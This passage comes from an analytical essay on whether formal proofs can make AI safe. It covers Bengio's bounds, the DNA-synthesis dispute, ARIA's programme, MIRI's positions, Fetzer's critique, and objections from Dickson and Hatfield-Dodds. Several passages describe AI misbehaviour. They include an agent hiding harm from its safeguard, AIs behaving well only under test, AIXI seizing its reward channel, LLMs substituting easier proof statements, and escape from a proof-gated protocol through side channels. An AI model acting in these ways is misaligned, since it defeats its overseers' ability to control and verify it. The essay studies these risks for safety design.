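2. The cautious theory has the largest product, so P(τ*|D)·f(τ*) ≤ P(τ′|D)·f(τ′).
3. Replacing P(τ′|D) on the right by the larger P(τ*|D) and dividing both sides by it gives f(τ*) ≤ f(τ′).

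The words "after enough data" matter a great deal. Suppose that a car has three theories about the road ahead, with these made-up figures:

| Theory | Probability given the data | Chance of a crash | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Snow | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.018 |
| Ice | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.0095 |

Snow has the largest product, so the verifier puts the risk at 20%. An average weighted by probability would have given 2.8%. The 20% figure is a valid upper bound if the road is dry or snowy, but if it is icy, the real risk is 95%. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the data have not yet made ice the leading theory. The theorem guarantees that they eventually will, but it sets no time limit, and a car that has to brake on ice to collect those data may crash first.

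The theorem also requires the observations to be independent samples from an unchanging source. A road that freezes at dusk violates this condition. Bengio and colleagues show by example that without it, the true theory need not become the most probable one. For other kinds of data they derive bounds that hold only with some probability, and raising that probability generally loosens the bound. Their results also assume exact probabilities, which computers can usually only approximate. They leave finding a source of data about harm to future work, and note that an agent could tamper with the safeguard by steering towards states in which harm goes unrecorded.

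The most demanding assumption is that the list of theories includes the true one from the start, with a probability above zero. If it is missing, more data raises the probability of the listed theories closest to it. Suppose the car's list contains only the friction coefficients 0.82 and 0.40, and the real value is 0.10. Each measurement raises the probability it assigns to 0.40, the closer of the two. It calculates that it can stop from 30 m/s within 130 m, but on this road it needs 474 m. The verifier's bound then applies to the nearest theory and not to the road. Like a sound overapproximation, the method works only if the model includes the truth, and collecting more data does not add a missing theory to the list.

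### The dispute over DNA synthesis

Laboratories use DNA synthesis machines to make DNA to order, and someone could request a sequence to do harm. One example in the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues is an AI that verifies, for each order, that the risk of harmful use stays below a cautious limit.

Andrew Dickson, who doubts that proofs can guarantee anything about physical systems, argued that this is hopeless. According to Ammann, Dickson's reason was that predicting whether a virus will make people ill requires simulating an entire human body at the level of molecules, which nobody can do.

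Ammann answers that Dickson is asking for precision when caution would be enough. Predicting exactly how ill a person would become might require a simulated body. Ruling out infection takes a far smaller model, because it only requires identifying one step that every infection has to go through and refusing any sequence that might be capable of it. However, the machine also refuses some harmless orders, including ones for useful therapies.

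The logic of this reply is correct. If every dangerous order has a certain property, a machine that refuses all orders with that property refuses all the dangerous ones. But the premise is a physical assumption about biology, and the check would have to detect the property every time. A test for infection also does not cover the toxic chemicals in the paper's example. Ammann sketches a larger defence system around the check, partly to recover the useful orders it would block, and concedes that this is too hard for current capabilities.

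Hatfield-Dodds had also brought up DNA synthesis in a talk that criticised formal verification. Omohundro replied, in a comment on Ammann's essay, that a biosafety board, not the machine, was meant to decide which sequences are safe. The board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show that the machine makes nothing else, even if a hostile AI places the orders. Elsewhere in their paper, Dalrymple and colleagues mention machines that provably cannot make "certain pathogens", which suggests a list of forbidden sequences instead.

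With either list, the proof no longer needs a model of disease, since the machine only has to compare each order with the list. A forbidden list lets through any danger that nobody has thought of, while a permitted list delays every harmless new sequence until the board approves it. A proof for a list looks feasible, but the safety it provides depends on the judgement of whoever wrote the list. Dickson did have grounds for criticising a more ambitious version, because the paper's longer example requires the AI to reject any sequence that could help to produce something harmful. That open-ended version remains doubtful until somebody produces a bound like Ammann's.

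### Does every safety strategy rest on assumptions?

Dalrymple and colleagues expect the objection that the world is too complex to model, and reply that it would count against every other approach as well. Anyone who considers an AI safe is relying on beliefs about the world, and a world model makes those beliefs explicit. If nobody can model the world well enough to ensure that an AI meets a specification, they argue, then presumably nobody can ensure it in any other way.

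This is a good answer to critics who object to proofs merely for having premises. But the conclusion goes too far, because people can have strong evidence that something is safe without a model of why. Doctors can learn from a trial that a drug seldom harms patients before anyone understands how it works. A car that has stopped on a thousand icy roads will probably stop on the next one, even if its engineers are wrong about friction. Such tests rest on one broad assumption, that the future will be like the tests. A proof replaces this with many specific assumptions, which are easier to inspect but can each be wrong.

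A better argument in the paper is that the broad assumption tends to fail in the most dangerous cases. An AI that can distinguish a test from real use may behave well only in tests. People may also change their behaviour, as when drivers become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them. A proof that covers a wide enough set of behaviours would still hold after such changes. The paper also reports that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory has since reduced failures to less than 0.4% per decade. This is evidence for modelling rather than for proof, and the loads on a bridge do not adapt to find its weakest point, as an AI or people might.

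They add that an AI could threaten humanity only if it could reliably carry out complicated plans, so accurate models of the world must be possible. But the AI's model may be inside a neural network that nobody can audit. A verifier's model also has to cover every plan that might work, whereas an attacker's only has to predict the results of one that does.

Hatfield-Dodds complains that, across the debate, advocates of guaranteed safe AI talk about closed, well-understood fields when they argue that it is feasible, but about the dangers of advanced AI in general when they argue that it is important. He concedes that these are often different people. Ammann links the two arguments by suggesting that many narrow applications, such as verified software for power grids and water supplies, would leave a hostile AI or a criminal with fewer ways to cause havoc. That would be valuable, but it would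 protect the targets of an attack without making the AI itself safe.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded this line of work since mid-2024, through a programme that Dalrymple launched and first directed. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists a budget of £59 million. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. A successful demonstration was meant to build a consensus that developers should release powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

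So far the programme has mostly produced theory. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* site lists 22 theoretical projects, including one on supermartingale certificates. Together the teams are meant to define languages in which people, and later AI systems, can write world models, specifications and proof certificates. They are meant to produce a single document about as long as a dissertation.

A team called SAILS interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains. It built a library of mathematical models of how the chains operate, and is working with companies to develop AI tools based on those models. In May 2026 Ammann still described certified control of physical systems as something the programme hoped to achieve.

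In late 2025, ARIA cancelled a competition that would have given one organisation £18 million to develop the machine learning that a gatekeeper would need. The work was due to run from early 2026 to the end of 2027. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that he would probably have rejected every applicant. General-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, so he thought that many of the capabilities it was meant to fund would soon arrive anyway. ARIA moved the money to software tools for modelling and proof, and Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was now a formally verified firewall.

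In 2026 ARIA also dropped a planned funding round for applications in physical systems and prioritized cybersecurity. The physical demonstrations were meant to show that gatekeepers are much safer than open access to a general chatbot. That rationale depended on the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, which ARIA now considers disproved. Ammann took over as director, with Dalrymple as technical adviser. In her revised plan, she judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely and aims to make society more resilient instead.

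ARIA attributes these changes to the pace of AI progress, not to any failure of its world models, so they are not evidence that cautious models don't work, but they do postpone the test. A firewall is an unusually easy case for nondeterminism because it can still do its job when the proof allows an attacker to send any data. A power grid could not do its job if it had to withstand any possible weather and demand.

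The 2026 funding call invited some teams to build and verify security-critical components and others to attack them. ARIA's *Funded projects* page later showed rolling funding for the builders. It listed several of the theory projects as closed and others as still active. Ammann intends to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature, but the programme is due to end in 2027.

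## The view that proofs support a design but cannot certify its effects

Critics have often accused Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), of demanding a "provably friendly" AI, one with a proof that it will act in humanity's interest. MIRI's staff try to avoid the phrase. In the 2013 essay on the limits of proofs, Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, argued that no system can be provably secure, safe or friendly in the strongest sense.

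He gave two reasons, illustrating both with cases from cryptography: developers can never be certain that a specification captures everything they care about, or that a complex proof contains no mistake. He thought that friendliness would be much harder to specify than security because it involves a lot of philosophy, which humans are notoriously bad at. He still valued proofs because they are more precise than any other method and complement testing.

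The icy road example doesn't quite fit either reason, because only the premise about braking is false. Muehlhauser discussed a similar case, attacks that measure a computer's power use, but he treated them as something the formal requirements had left out.

### Does an unproved design always fail?

Muehlhauser summed up MIRI's message in the slogan that a friendly AI its makers have proved correct might work, but if "we don't prove it correct, it definitely won't work."

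The first half of the slogan follows from his two reasons, but the second does not. His arguments show that a proof can raise the probability that a design is safe, but they don't show that the probability is zero without one. Drivers relied on brakes for decades before anybody proved a theorem about a braking controller, and they usually stopped safely. A note to the same essay also weakens the slogan. According to the note, MIRI doesn't expect to verify an entire AI, and perhaps only the top control layer would be open to proof, so all the other layers would have to work without one.

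*Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a critique of MIRI under its earlier name, the Singularity Institute, argued that even an imperfect safety measure is better than nothing. It added that anyone whose intuition puts the failure rate of informal methods at 99% should probably lower that estimate to 70%. Researchers could then develop stopgap measures and theory in parallel. To justify rejecting imperfect measures, MIRI would need a separate argument that small imperfections are fatal. Yudkowsky made such an argument about AI systems that rewrite their own code.

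### Ten thousand steps

In a 2005 mailing-list message that Muehlhauser quotes, Yudkowsky argued that proof is special because its reliability doesn't fall with length. If the axioms are consistent, a proof with ten thousand steps is as reliable as one with ten, because the steps are not independent sources of failure. Proof still doesn't provide certainty, since the axioms might be inconsistent.

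In a formal proof, a valid step from true statements always leads to another true statement, so extra steps add no risk. In most other long arguments, the risk builds up with each step, as it does for a world model that may err at every step. If each step is right with probability 0.999, independently of the others, the probability that all of them are right is about 0.99 for ten steps but only about one in 22,000 for ten thousand.

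Axioms can be consistent and still prove some false statements. But if consistent axioms cover basic arithmetic, they cannot prove a false statement of the form "this program never deletes that file". If the program did delete the file on some run, a record of that run up to the deletion would amount to a proof that it does. The axioms would then prove both the claim and its opposite, so they would be inconsistent.

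Someone still has to check every step of a ten-thousand-step proof, and people are bad at this. Yudkowsky's example was a computer processor. No algorithm known in 2005 could have found by itself, within the age of the universe, a proof that the design was correct, but engineers could choose the intermediate results and let a machine verify the proof. Machine checking lowers the risk of error but does not remove it, because the checking program may have a bug. A longer proof is more likely to trigger such a bug, but the risk can never exceed the chance that the checker has one. Gwern points out in *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* that proofs are unreliable in practice, which limits how much confidence anyone should place in them.

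### An AI that rewrites itself

Yudkowsky expected a powerful AI to improve itself by rewriting its own code many times. Each rewrite could damage the code that determines its goals. If each one carries a fixed, independent risk of this, however small, failure becomes almost certain after enough rewrites, and better testing only delays it.

A proof could prevent this accumulation if the AI adopted a new version only after proving that the new version keeps the same goals and follows the same rule about rewrites. If the first version had both properties, every later one would too. Yudkowsky described a more modest hope in an October 2013 discussion with several sceptics, published as Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014). The AI's reasoning about the world would be probabilistic and would only probably work, but the core that controls self-modification would be like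 theorem-proving, so that rewrites would not each add a new chance of error.

This supports the slogan much better than Muehlhauser's two reasons do. It still assumes that the AI makes many far-reaching changes to itself, and that later versions don't repair the damage from earlier ones. Yudkowsky defended the second assumption by comparing goals with beliefs. An AI that comes to believe that objects fall upwards will soon notice its mistake or stop functioning. But if a tenth of its goals change and the rest stay the same, nothing it observes will show that the change was a mistake.

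An AI could protect its goals more simply by copying the file that contains them, since computers can copy files almost perfectly. But the effect of the file depends on the code that reads it, and that code changes too. Yudkowsky expected 10% of the work to go into getting the basic rule for the AI's goals right, and 90% into making the rest of the AI preserve that rule as it improved itself.

The proposal also has a problem in logic. Suppose the AI and its next version both rely on proofs in a formal system T. To approve the next version, the AI would try to prove in T that whatever T proves is true. Löb's theorem shows that if T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T also proves P. If T could prove that everything it proves is true, it would prove "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", and by the theorem it would also prove that 0 = 1. A consistent T therefore cannot prove that everything it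 proves is true.

One way around the problem is to start with a stronger system than the next version will need. Let T₁ be T plus the axiom that everything T proves is true, let T₂ add the same axiom about T₁, and so on. An AI that uses T₅ can approve a successor that uses T₄, but after five rewrites it has no levels left. An anonymous reviewer of MIRI's research suggested adding as many levels as necessary. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* (2016), Nate Soares, who had succeeded Muehlhauser as director, replied that finite approaches help in a sense but don't address the underlying problem, which is that the best models of abstract reasoning cannot handle reasoning about themselves. He agreed with the reviewers that reasoning with probabilities would probably avoid this obstacle, since humans more or less trust themselves without proof. But an AI that judges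 each rewrite to be only probably safe may bring back the independent errors that Yudkowsky wanted to eliminate.

### Proofs about goals and not about effects

None of these theorems is about the outside world. Muehlhauser wrote that if Yudkowsky ever spoke of a provably friendly AI, he probably meant proofs about its internal structure, not its behaviour in the physical world. Yudkowsky confirmed this in the 2013 discussion, saying the theorems would concern the AI's reasoning because transistors have the structure of formal logic and the AI's environment doesn't. Muehlhauser added that developers who verify software agents today can prove things about the core of an agent's decision-making but "can't formally verify against the universe".

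One could prove that a car's program lowers its estimate of friction whenever the wheels slip, and that no software update will ever remove this behaviour. Such a proof needs assumptions about the car's computer but none about the road. It would be useful, but the car might still hit an obstacle the first time it drives on ice.

A theorem about preserving goals applies to bad goals as well as good ones. Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that makes people happy because this is its only way to make them smile. Once it is powerful enough to produce smiling faces directly, it covers the world with them and no longer makes anyone happy. The AI knows the difference between a smile and happiness, but its programmers have misunderstood its goal. Even if the AI had proved that each rewrite of itself preserved its goal, it would still have had this one.

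Two of the sceptics, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who now heads the AI company Anthropic, doubted that proof was the right response to such problems. Steinhardt thought that an AI with such crude goals would fail long before it became dangerous, because any capable system has to cope with a constantly changing world. Amodei suggested that safety and competence may go together, so that many potentially dangerous AIs would not work. Steinhardt also preferred statistical guarantees to theorem-proving. He said that spacecraft software benefits from there not being much in space, and that its methods don't carry over well to more complicated settings.

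Yudkowsky accepted the statistical guarantee that if 1,000 random draws from a barrel go well, the next draw from the same barrel probably will too. But he argued that one trial in reality after ten thousand successes in simulation is not another draw from the same barrel, especially if the AI has become far more capable in between. He agreed that an AI has to work to be safe, but saw no reason why working would be enough. These are good objections to relying on tests, but they don't show that proofs would do better. The AI in his example goes wrong through a misunderstood goal, and a proof that the AI keeps its goal cannot correct the misunderstanding.

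### How MIRI's position changed

MIRI also saw a use for mathematics in finding flaws in a design before anyone builds it, which can be valuable even if nobody can prove the corrected design safe. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), Yudkowsky described a specialist in friendly AI as someone who can see from the equations what a system would do in the real world. His example was AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent that maximises a reward signal. Its equations imply that it would try to seize control of the channel that delivers the reward.

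MIRI (2015) developed this idea in a statement of its research approach, which called extensive testing essential but not sufficient. It cited a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design a circuit that produces a regular oscillation. One solution turned tracks on the circuit board into a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer, instead of using capacitors as a human engineer would have. Tests on a simulated board would not have revealed this unless somebody had thought to simulate radio reception, and neither would a proof about a board modeled without radio.

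MIRI therefore looked for problems that nobody knew how to solve even with unlimited computing power. One was how to program a computer the size of Jupiter to make as much diamond as possible. The program would have to find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world, and keep track of them if that model later changed to represent atoms as made of smaller particles. MIRI compared this work to Claude Shannon's 1950 description of a program for perfect chess, which no computer could run. Shannon's description supplied concepts that chess programmers needed, and 46 years later a practical program beat the world champion. By this account, the purpose of the mathematics is to understand AI well enough to design it, rather than to certify that a design is safe.

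By 2016 little remained of the slogan's demand for proof. Soares agreed with a reviewer that developers most likely won't be able to prove strong claims about the AI systems they build. He expected that practical advanced AI would not be based on logic, and wrote that building AI out of theorem provers that reason about themselves was "in no way the goal". He thought his main disagreement with the reviewers was about how hard it is to make a very capable AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons.

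MIRI later lost hope that researchers would reach that understanding in time. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recounts that Yudkowsky announced a strategy of "death with dignity" on 1 April 2022. The post was ostensibly an April Fool's joke, but in it Yudkowsky declared it obvious that humanity would not solve the problem of aligning AI with human interests. In If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares answer "No" when asked whether they want provably safe AI. They write that a proof might not apply to what an AI does, because we might be wrong about how the world works. This is the ice problem, which Muehlhauser's two reasons did not quite cover.

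They also write that a demand for proof probably wouldn't be worth meeting even if someone could meet it, and that society should take justified risks. They compare AI development to a car heading for a cliff, where nobody needs a theorem about seatbelts to know that the driver should stop. MIRI thus still holds that proofs cannot certify effects, but it no longer claims that every unproved design must fail. It is now pessimistic because people understand so little about the systems that companies are building.

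### Proofs as one layer of defence

Quinn Dougherty, who promotes formal methods for AI security, shares MIRI's doubts that proofs can certify effects but is more optimistic about what they can do now. In 2025 Dougherty argued that a proof about software closes the gap between the code and its specification, but not the gap between the specification and the world. An attacker can still exploit a bad specification or a side channel (a physical effect, such as timing or power use, that leaks information).

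Dougherty therefore treats proof as one of several layers of defence. Security engineers compare such layers to slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places, so the next layer may stop an attack that gets through one. A verified component may have no flaws, but the system around it still does. Omohundro told Dougherty that he would rather try to close the world gap than fully embrace layered defence. The Swiss cheese comparison works best when the holes are unrelated, but a capable AI would look for a single weakness that gets it through every layer, such as a side channel in hardware that they all share.

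Dougherty would direct part of the verification effort to ordinary software that many people depend on, such as SSH, which administrators use to log in to distant computers. Verified infrastructure is useful in any case and, as Ammann also argues, would hinder a hostile AI. *Funding formal methods for the cyberpocalypse* proposes that philanthropists pay for AI-assisted proofs to harden existing software on a large scale, but warns that this would be very expensive and would have to happen very quickly.

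The other is the interface between an AI and everything else. Under the protocol Dougherty favours, an AI can affect the world only by submitting code along with proofs that it meets a specification from the AI's overseers. Dougherty thinks a superintelligence could probably still escape through side channels. The plan is a bet that AI will become extremely good at writing proofs before it becomes that dangerous.

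As in Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme, the overseers have to supply the specification because an AI could otherwise prove something weaker. Jones (2026) warns in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs* that language models writing proofs for the proof checker Lean sometimes replace the original statement with an easier one without showing that the two are equivalent. Under the protocol, a checker can compare the proved statement with the one on file and reject any substitute.

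The protocol is still limited by its specifications. Dougherty is most confident in specifications for pure functions, which are programs that only turn an input into an output. The specification for a sorting program, for example, is that the output contains the same items as the input, in the right order. A complete specification is much harder to write for a program that sends messages or moves machinery, and Dougherty expects that an AI under pressure to achieve a goal will exploit any specification of human values. The protocol is therefore more convincing for an AI that writes sorting routines than for one that runs a company.

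### What should be proved?

MIRI and Dougherty agree that no theorem will certify what an AI does to the world, but they differ on what to prove. In 2013, MIRI wanted proofs about the AI itself, especially the part that controls its goals and how it rewrites itself. Dougherty wants proofs about the software around the AI and is not trying to prove the AI correct. Dougherty considers proofs about the trained neural network a dead end, mainly because they would take too many resources for large models.

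The choice depends partly on how AI develops. Yudkowsky was thinking of an AI designed for safety from the start that may then improve itself very rapidly. If it can soon get round any barrier, only its goals can keep people safe. Dougherty expects a period in which AI can write excellent proofs but cannot yet defeat the defences built with them. Those defences are more useful the longer this period lasts.

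Dougherty's proposal has a practical advantage because the software already exists and people can state what much of it should do. MIRI never had a design for a friendly AI to prove its theorems about. But proofs about surrounding software don't address the problem MIRI wanted to solve. A verified SSH program can keep out an AI that has no valid key, but it won't restrain an AI that a company has given one.

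## The view that proofs cannot guarantee what a physical machine does

Dougherty's protocol works only if verified software behaves on a real computer as its proof describes. The philosopher James Fetzer argued that no proof can guarantee this. In *Program Verification* (Fetzer, 1988), he wrote that deduction can verify algorithms, which are logical structures, but not programs, which are causal models of those structures. He concluded that verification as a completely reliable guarantee of what programs do is "not even a theoretical possibility".

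### Fetzer's argument

The argument has five steps:

1. A proof can establish its conclusion with certainty only if the conclusion is about abstract objects, such as numbers.
2. An algorithm is an abstract object, so a proof can establish with certainty what it does.
3. A program that runs on a computer is part of a physical system of causes and effects.
4. People can find out how a physical system behaves only by observation, which never gives certainty.
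5. So no proof can guarantee what a program will do when it runs.

The automatic brake's rule, which compares the gap with v·t + v²/(2b), is an algorithm, but a physical chip makes the comparison. If the chip overheats, it may let the car drive on when the rule requires full braking.

Fetzer later wrote, in *What's Right and Wrong About Charles Martin's Position* (1990), that he had been attacking C. A. R. Hoare, one of the founders of program verification. Hoare had called programming an exact science because one could in principle work out from a program's text everything it would do in a given environment. The logician Jon Barwise, who reviewed the dispute in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), later pointed out that "environment" is ambiguous. Fetzer is right if it means the physical surroundings, while Hoare is right if it means a mathematical model of them,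 though his result is then only as useful as the model is accurate. Hoare was more careful in a passage quoted in the University at Buffalo's bibliography *Can Programs Be Verified?*, where he expected proofs to give a confidence "limited only by the reliability of the electronics".

DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis had already attacked verification in 1979, but they questioned whether the proofs are valid. They argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because their colleagues check it, whereas nobody wants to read long, boring proofs about programs. Computers can now check such proofs, which largely resolves that objection, but Fetzer's argument applies even if every proof is valid.

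### The replies

Many computer scientists were furious, and some accused the journal's editor of publishing an "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" article. William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young replied more calmly that a physical logic gate does not always behave like the mathematical function it represents, but that the difference is too small to matter. They argued that if nobody could relate the gate to the function, physical science would be impossible too. They saw verification as a science that makes highly accurate predictions about computers. This is a reasonable aim, but by adopting it they concede Fetzer's last step, because even highly accurate predictions can be wrong.

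The editor then invited John Dobson and Brian Randell to put the dispute into perspective. They thought that supporters of verification had oversold it and that Fetzer had misunderstood what a proof is for. In their view, a proof shows that certain kinds of error are impossible, which is evidence that the program will run correctly.

Barwise defended verification as ordinary applied mathematics. A theorem about the solar system is about a mathematical model of it, and astronomers rely on it because observations support the model. He thought both sides tended to confuse models with the things they represent. Computers fit their models unusually well, because people build them and know how they work. If Fetzer's argument ruled out verifying programs, it would also rule out calculating whether a bridge will stand. Barwise's reply is the most convincing, but he limited it to the computer itself.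 He called modelling a computer "a piece of cake" compared with modelling the users of an air traffic control system. Showing that such a system is correct requires both, and the model of the users has to include what they believe, what they want and how well they can handle a mouse.

Ladkin (2019) gives a short counterexample to this view in *Fetzer*, a message to a mailing list on system safety. Verification compares a program with a specification. If the specification is a logical truth, such as "the machine prints 7 or it does not", every program meets it, and a one-step proof shows this with certainty. A version from 1995 uses a fridge, which satisfies such a specification even if it has no plug.

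The example refutes the literal claim that nobody can prove anything with certainty about a physical machine. But the proof is certain only because the specification rules nothing out. A useful specification rules out something that a broken machine might do, so a proof that the real machine meets it depends on the assumption that the machine isn't broken.

The logician Selmer Bringsjord accepts that physical causes are unreliable, but accuses Fetzer of refuting himself, like someone who uses a rule of inference to argue that the same rule is invalid. On one reading of the charge, Fetzer uses deduction to reach a firm conclusion about physical computers, which he says deduction cannot do. Fetzer can fairly reply that his conclusion is about what proofs can establish and doesn't predict what any particular computer will do.

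Hähnle, in *Program and Code* (2022), uses "program" for the mathematical object and "code" for what runs on a machine. He thinks Fetzer showed that nobody can verify code and wrongly inferred that nobody can verify programs. But even a program needs a stated context. Hähnle's example is a Java procedure that adds one to a whole number. A proof that it always adds one is valid for the integers of ordinary mathematics, but Java stores them in 32 bits, and adding one to 2,147,483,647 gives −2,147,483,648. Hähnle argues that turning programs into code introduces few errors in practice, because the tools are robust and the hardware corrects many faults. He agrees that Fetzer's criticism applies when nobody has specified the context.

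The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson, who co-signed one of the original letters to the journal, argues in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025) that Fetzer's reasoning works only against people who think verification makes testing unnecessary. Some people may have held that view. Charles Martin, one of Fetzer's fiercest critics, wrote that Hoare had stated it in print, and Martin called it folly.

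The seL4 developers still test their verified kernel, for example to measure its speed and check that its functions do what users expect. But Paulson warns that tests of software generalise badly. A driver who has taken a car round the block can guess how it will handle a steep hill, whereas software that runs well can still fail catastrophically under one trivial, very specific condition.

### What survives

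By 1990, when he posted *Some Issues Lying Beneath a Recent Exchange of Views* online, Fetzer was defending a modest position. He held that proofs provide only relative and inconclusive evidence about how programs perform, and that they should be one of several methods for assessing software. Martin agreed with practically all of this, and had already quoted textbooks from 1982 and 1985 to show that verification experts knew these points before Fetzer wrote about them.

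The view is right that any useful proof about a running machine depends on physical assumptions, and nearly everyone in the AI debate accepts this. But this doesn't make the assumptions doubtful or the proof worthless. For a computer chip under normal conditions, the assumptions are nearly always true.

An exchange in the same discussion illustrates a more serious risk. Ralph Johnson, of the University of Illinois, had heard that a radiation machine killed patients because an operator entered too high a dose. He said he would have put a fixed limit into the one subroutine that turns on the power, so that he would know the program could never request a fatal dose.

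Nancy Leveson, an expert witness in two lawsuits over the accidents, replied that the story was wrong. The machine, the Therac-25, had released the correct amount of radiation, but without the filter that should have weakened it before it reached the patient. Johnson's limit would have had to allow that amount, because it was correct with the filter in place. So a proof that his subroutine always enforced the limit would not have saved those patients.

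### A verified lander on Mars

Andrew Dickson argued online in 2024 that proofs are about symbols, and that for the AI threats people fear most, nobody will soon be able to connect those symbols to the world well enough for a strong guarantee. His objections do not depend on Fetzer's demand for certainty.

Dickson's main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool called PropCheck to rule out failures caused by bugs in the lander's software. They did not prove that the landing would succeed, or even that the computer would keep working if a transistor was defective. Dickson cites figures showing that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that computing and software account for about 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would prevent about 10 failures in every 100 missions, and 40 missions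 would still fail. Verifying the software is therefore worthwhile, but a mission with a 40% chance of failure is not safe.

Dickson adds that nobody has a proof of physical safety for any machine in use, including self-driving cars, although such a proof would be very valuable. Dickson argues that if these proofs were remotely practical, we should be able to name examples. Omohundro replied that the world's 5 million bridges rarely fail because engineers have precise rules for designing them, and that an AI could write those rules in Lean and prove that a new design follows them.

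Such a certificate would catch designs that break a rule. But part of the evidence that the rules themselves are safe is the long record of bridges that have stayed up. Nobody has comparable rules, or a comparable record, for an AI that acts on its own in the world.

A model for such an AI would have to include whatever the AI can affect. Dickson gives the example of a chatbot that must not spread misinformation. Its developer cannot know whether a user will post an answer on social media, put it in a political speech or email it to a stranger, so the developer cannot know whose minds to model. The specification is no easier to write, because even a genuine photograph can mislead people who see it out of context. A cautious model could allow for every possible reader, but the chatbot would then be allowed to say almost nothing.

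Even a perfect model needs data about the current state of the world. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping about one millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes. Dickson concludes that in the near term we won't have the measurements needed for strong guarantees about most AI threats.

A proof does not always need this much. The brake proof needs only the car's speed and a measurement of the gap with a known accuracy, not the position of every atom in the car. If the sensor can overstate the gap by up to 2 m, the car may hold its speed only when the reading is above 73.25 m, instead of 71.25 m. Dickson's objection is stronger where safety depends on something that nobody can measure well, such as what a particular person already believes.

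Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to help with modelling too. Dickson accepts that AI will get better at finding proofs, but considers modelling and measurement harder. Human experts have already spent millions of hours on these problems, so Dickson doubts that adding AI systems of the same ability would be decisive, and thinks that a superintelligence might be but would come too late. Dickson seems to underrate what a very large number of fast, cheap AI experts could do, although they would still have to wait for experimental results.

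### Threat modelling instead of a world model

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that a world model does not solve the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches the real world closely enough. He thinks verification should be one of several safety methods, but he would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why each item would or would not be a problem.

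He takes a similar shortcut in his own work. He maintains Hypothesis, a tool for testing Python programs that roughly a million developers use. The user states a property that should always hold, for example that sorting a list never changes its length, rather than writing a full specification. The tool then searches for an input that violates the property.

For the automatic brake, a list of threats might include ice, worn brake pads, pedestrians and a slow sensor. Someone could write this list in an hour, and might well notice the problem of ice sooner that way than by working through a proof that holds for any value of b. But the list alone does not show how the threats combine. Finding how much a slow sensor adds to the stopping distance requires a calculation like the one in the brake proof.

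Proof is therefore most useful when people know the dangers but cannot easily see how they interact. With advanced AI, people also fear dangers that nobody has identified, and a proof based on a fixed model doesn't address those. But a list of threats has the same weakness, since it contains only what somebody has thought of.

Hatfield-Dodds also objects that even a small AI model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Rounding errors in computer arithmetic add to the difficulty. He questions the proposal to use AI to write verified software instead of building generally capable AI. He likes verified software but doubts that it will match machine learning at what machine learning does best, so developers will still have to deal with the risks of machine learning systems. This is a problem for Tegmark's hope of translating what networks learn into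 code, because whatever cannot be translated into code that performs competitively stays unverified.

He also thinks that an AI that only answers questions will become an agent, because somebody will repeatedly ask it which action would be best and send each answer to a robot.

### Proving that a program harms no other system

A commenter on Dickson's essay raised a difficulty that applies even when only software is involved. The commenter thought programmers could prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once, and perhaps that it withstands nearly every attack, but that proving it is no threat to other software is much harder. For example, an old database server on the internet, running MySQL 5.1.32, might have an undiscovered fault that a certain sequence of ordinary requests triggers. The proof would have to show that the program never sends that sequence.

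Let A be the set of sequences that the program can send, and B the set of sequences that trigger a fault in the server. The program is harmless to the server if A and B have no members in common. A verifier can use the program's code to find A, or a larger set that contains it. But B depends on the server, and nobody can list the triggers of undiscovered faults. There are several ways to respond:

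- The programmer can make A empty. A program that sends nothing cannot trigger a fault, but it also cannot do anything useful for anyone else.
- The verifier can include the server's full code in the world model and work out B. This may be possible for one server, but the proof has to cover every version of every system that the program might contact.
- The server's owner can replace it with one that provably handles every possible request correctly. B is then empty, and it no longer matters what A contains.

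Replacing the server means the receiver has to supply the proof instead of the sender. With 1,000 programs and 1,000 servers, this takes 1,000 proofs rather than one for each of the million program-server pairs. It also protects against hostile programs that come with no proof.

Omohundro prefers this approach. He told Dickson's readers that he was focused on making infrastructure safe against attacks by AI. But this requires replacing old servers, and he expected that society would not replace insecure systems on a large scale until a major disaster forced it to.

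The approach also doesn't work for people. Nobody can redesign the human body to resist every virus, or the human mind to resist every form of manipulation. A proof that an AI will not harm people therefore has to account for people as they are, including weaknesses nobody has discovered.

### Is this the machine in the proof?

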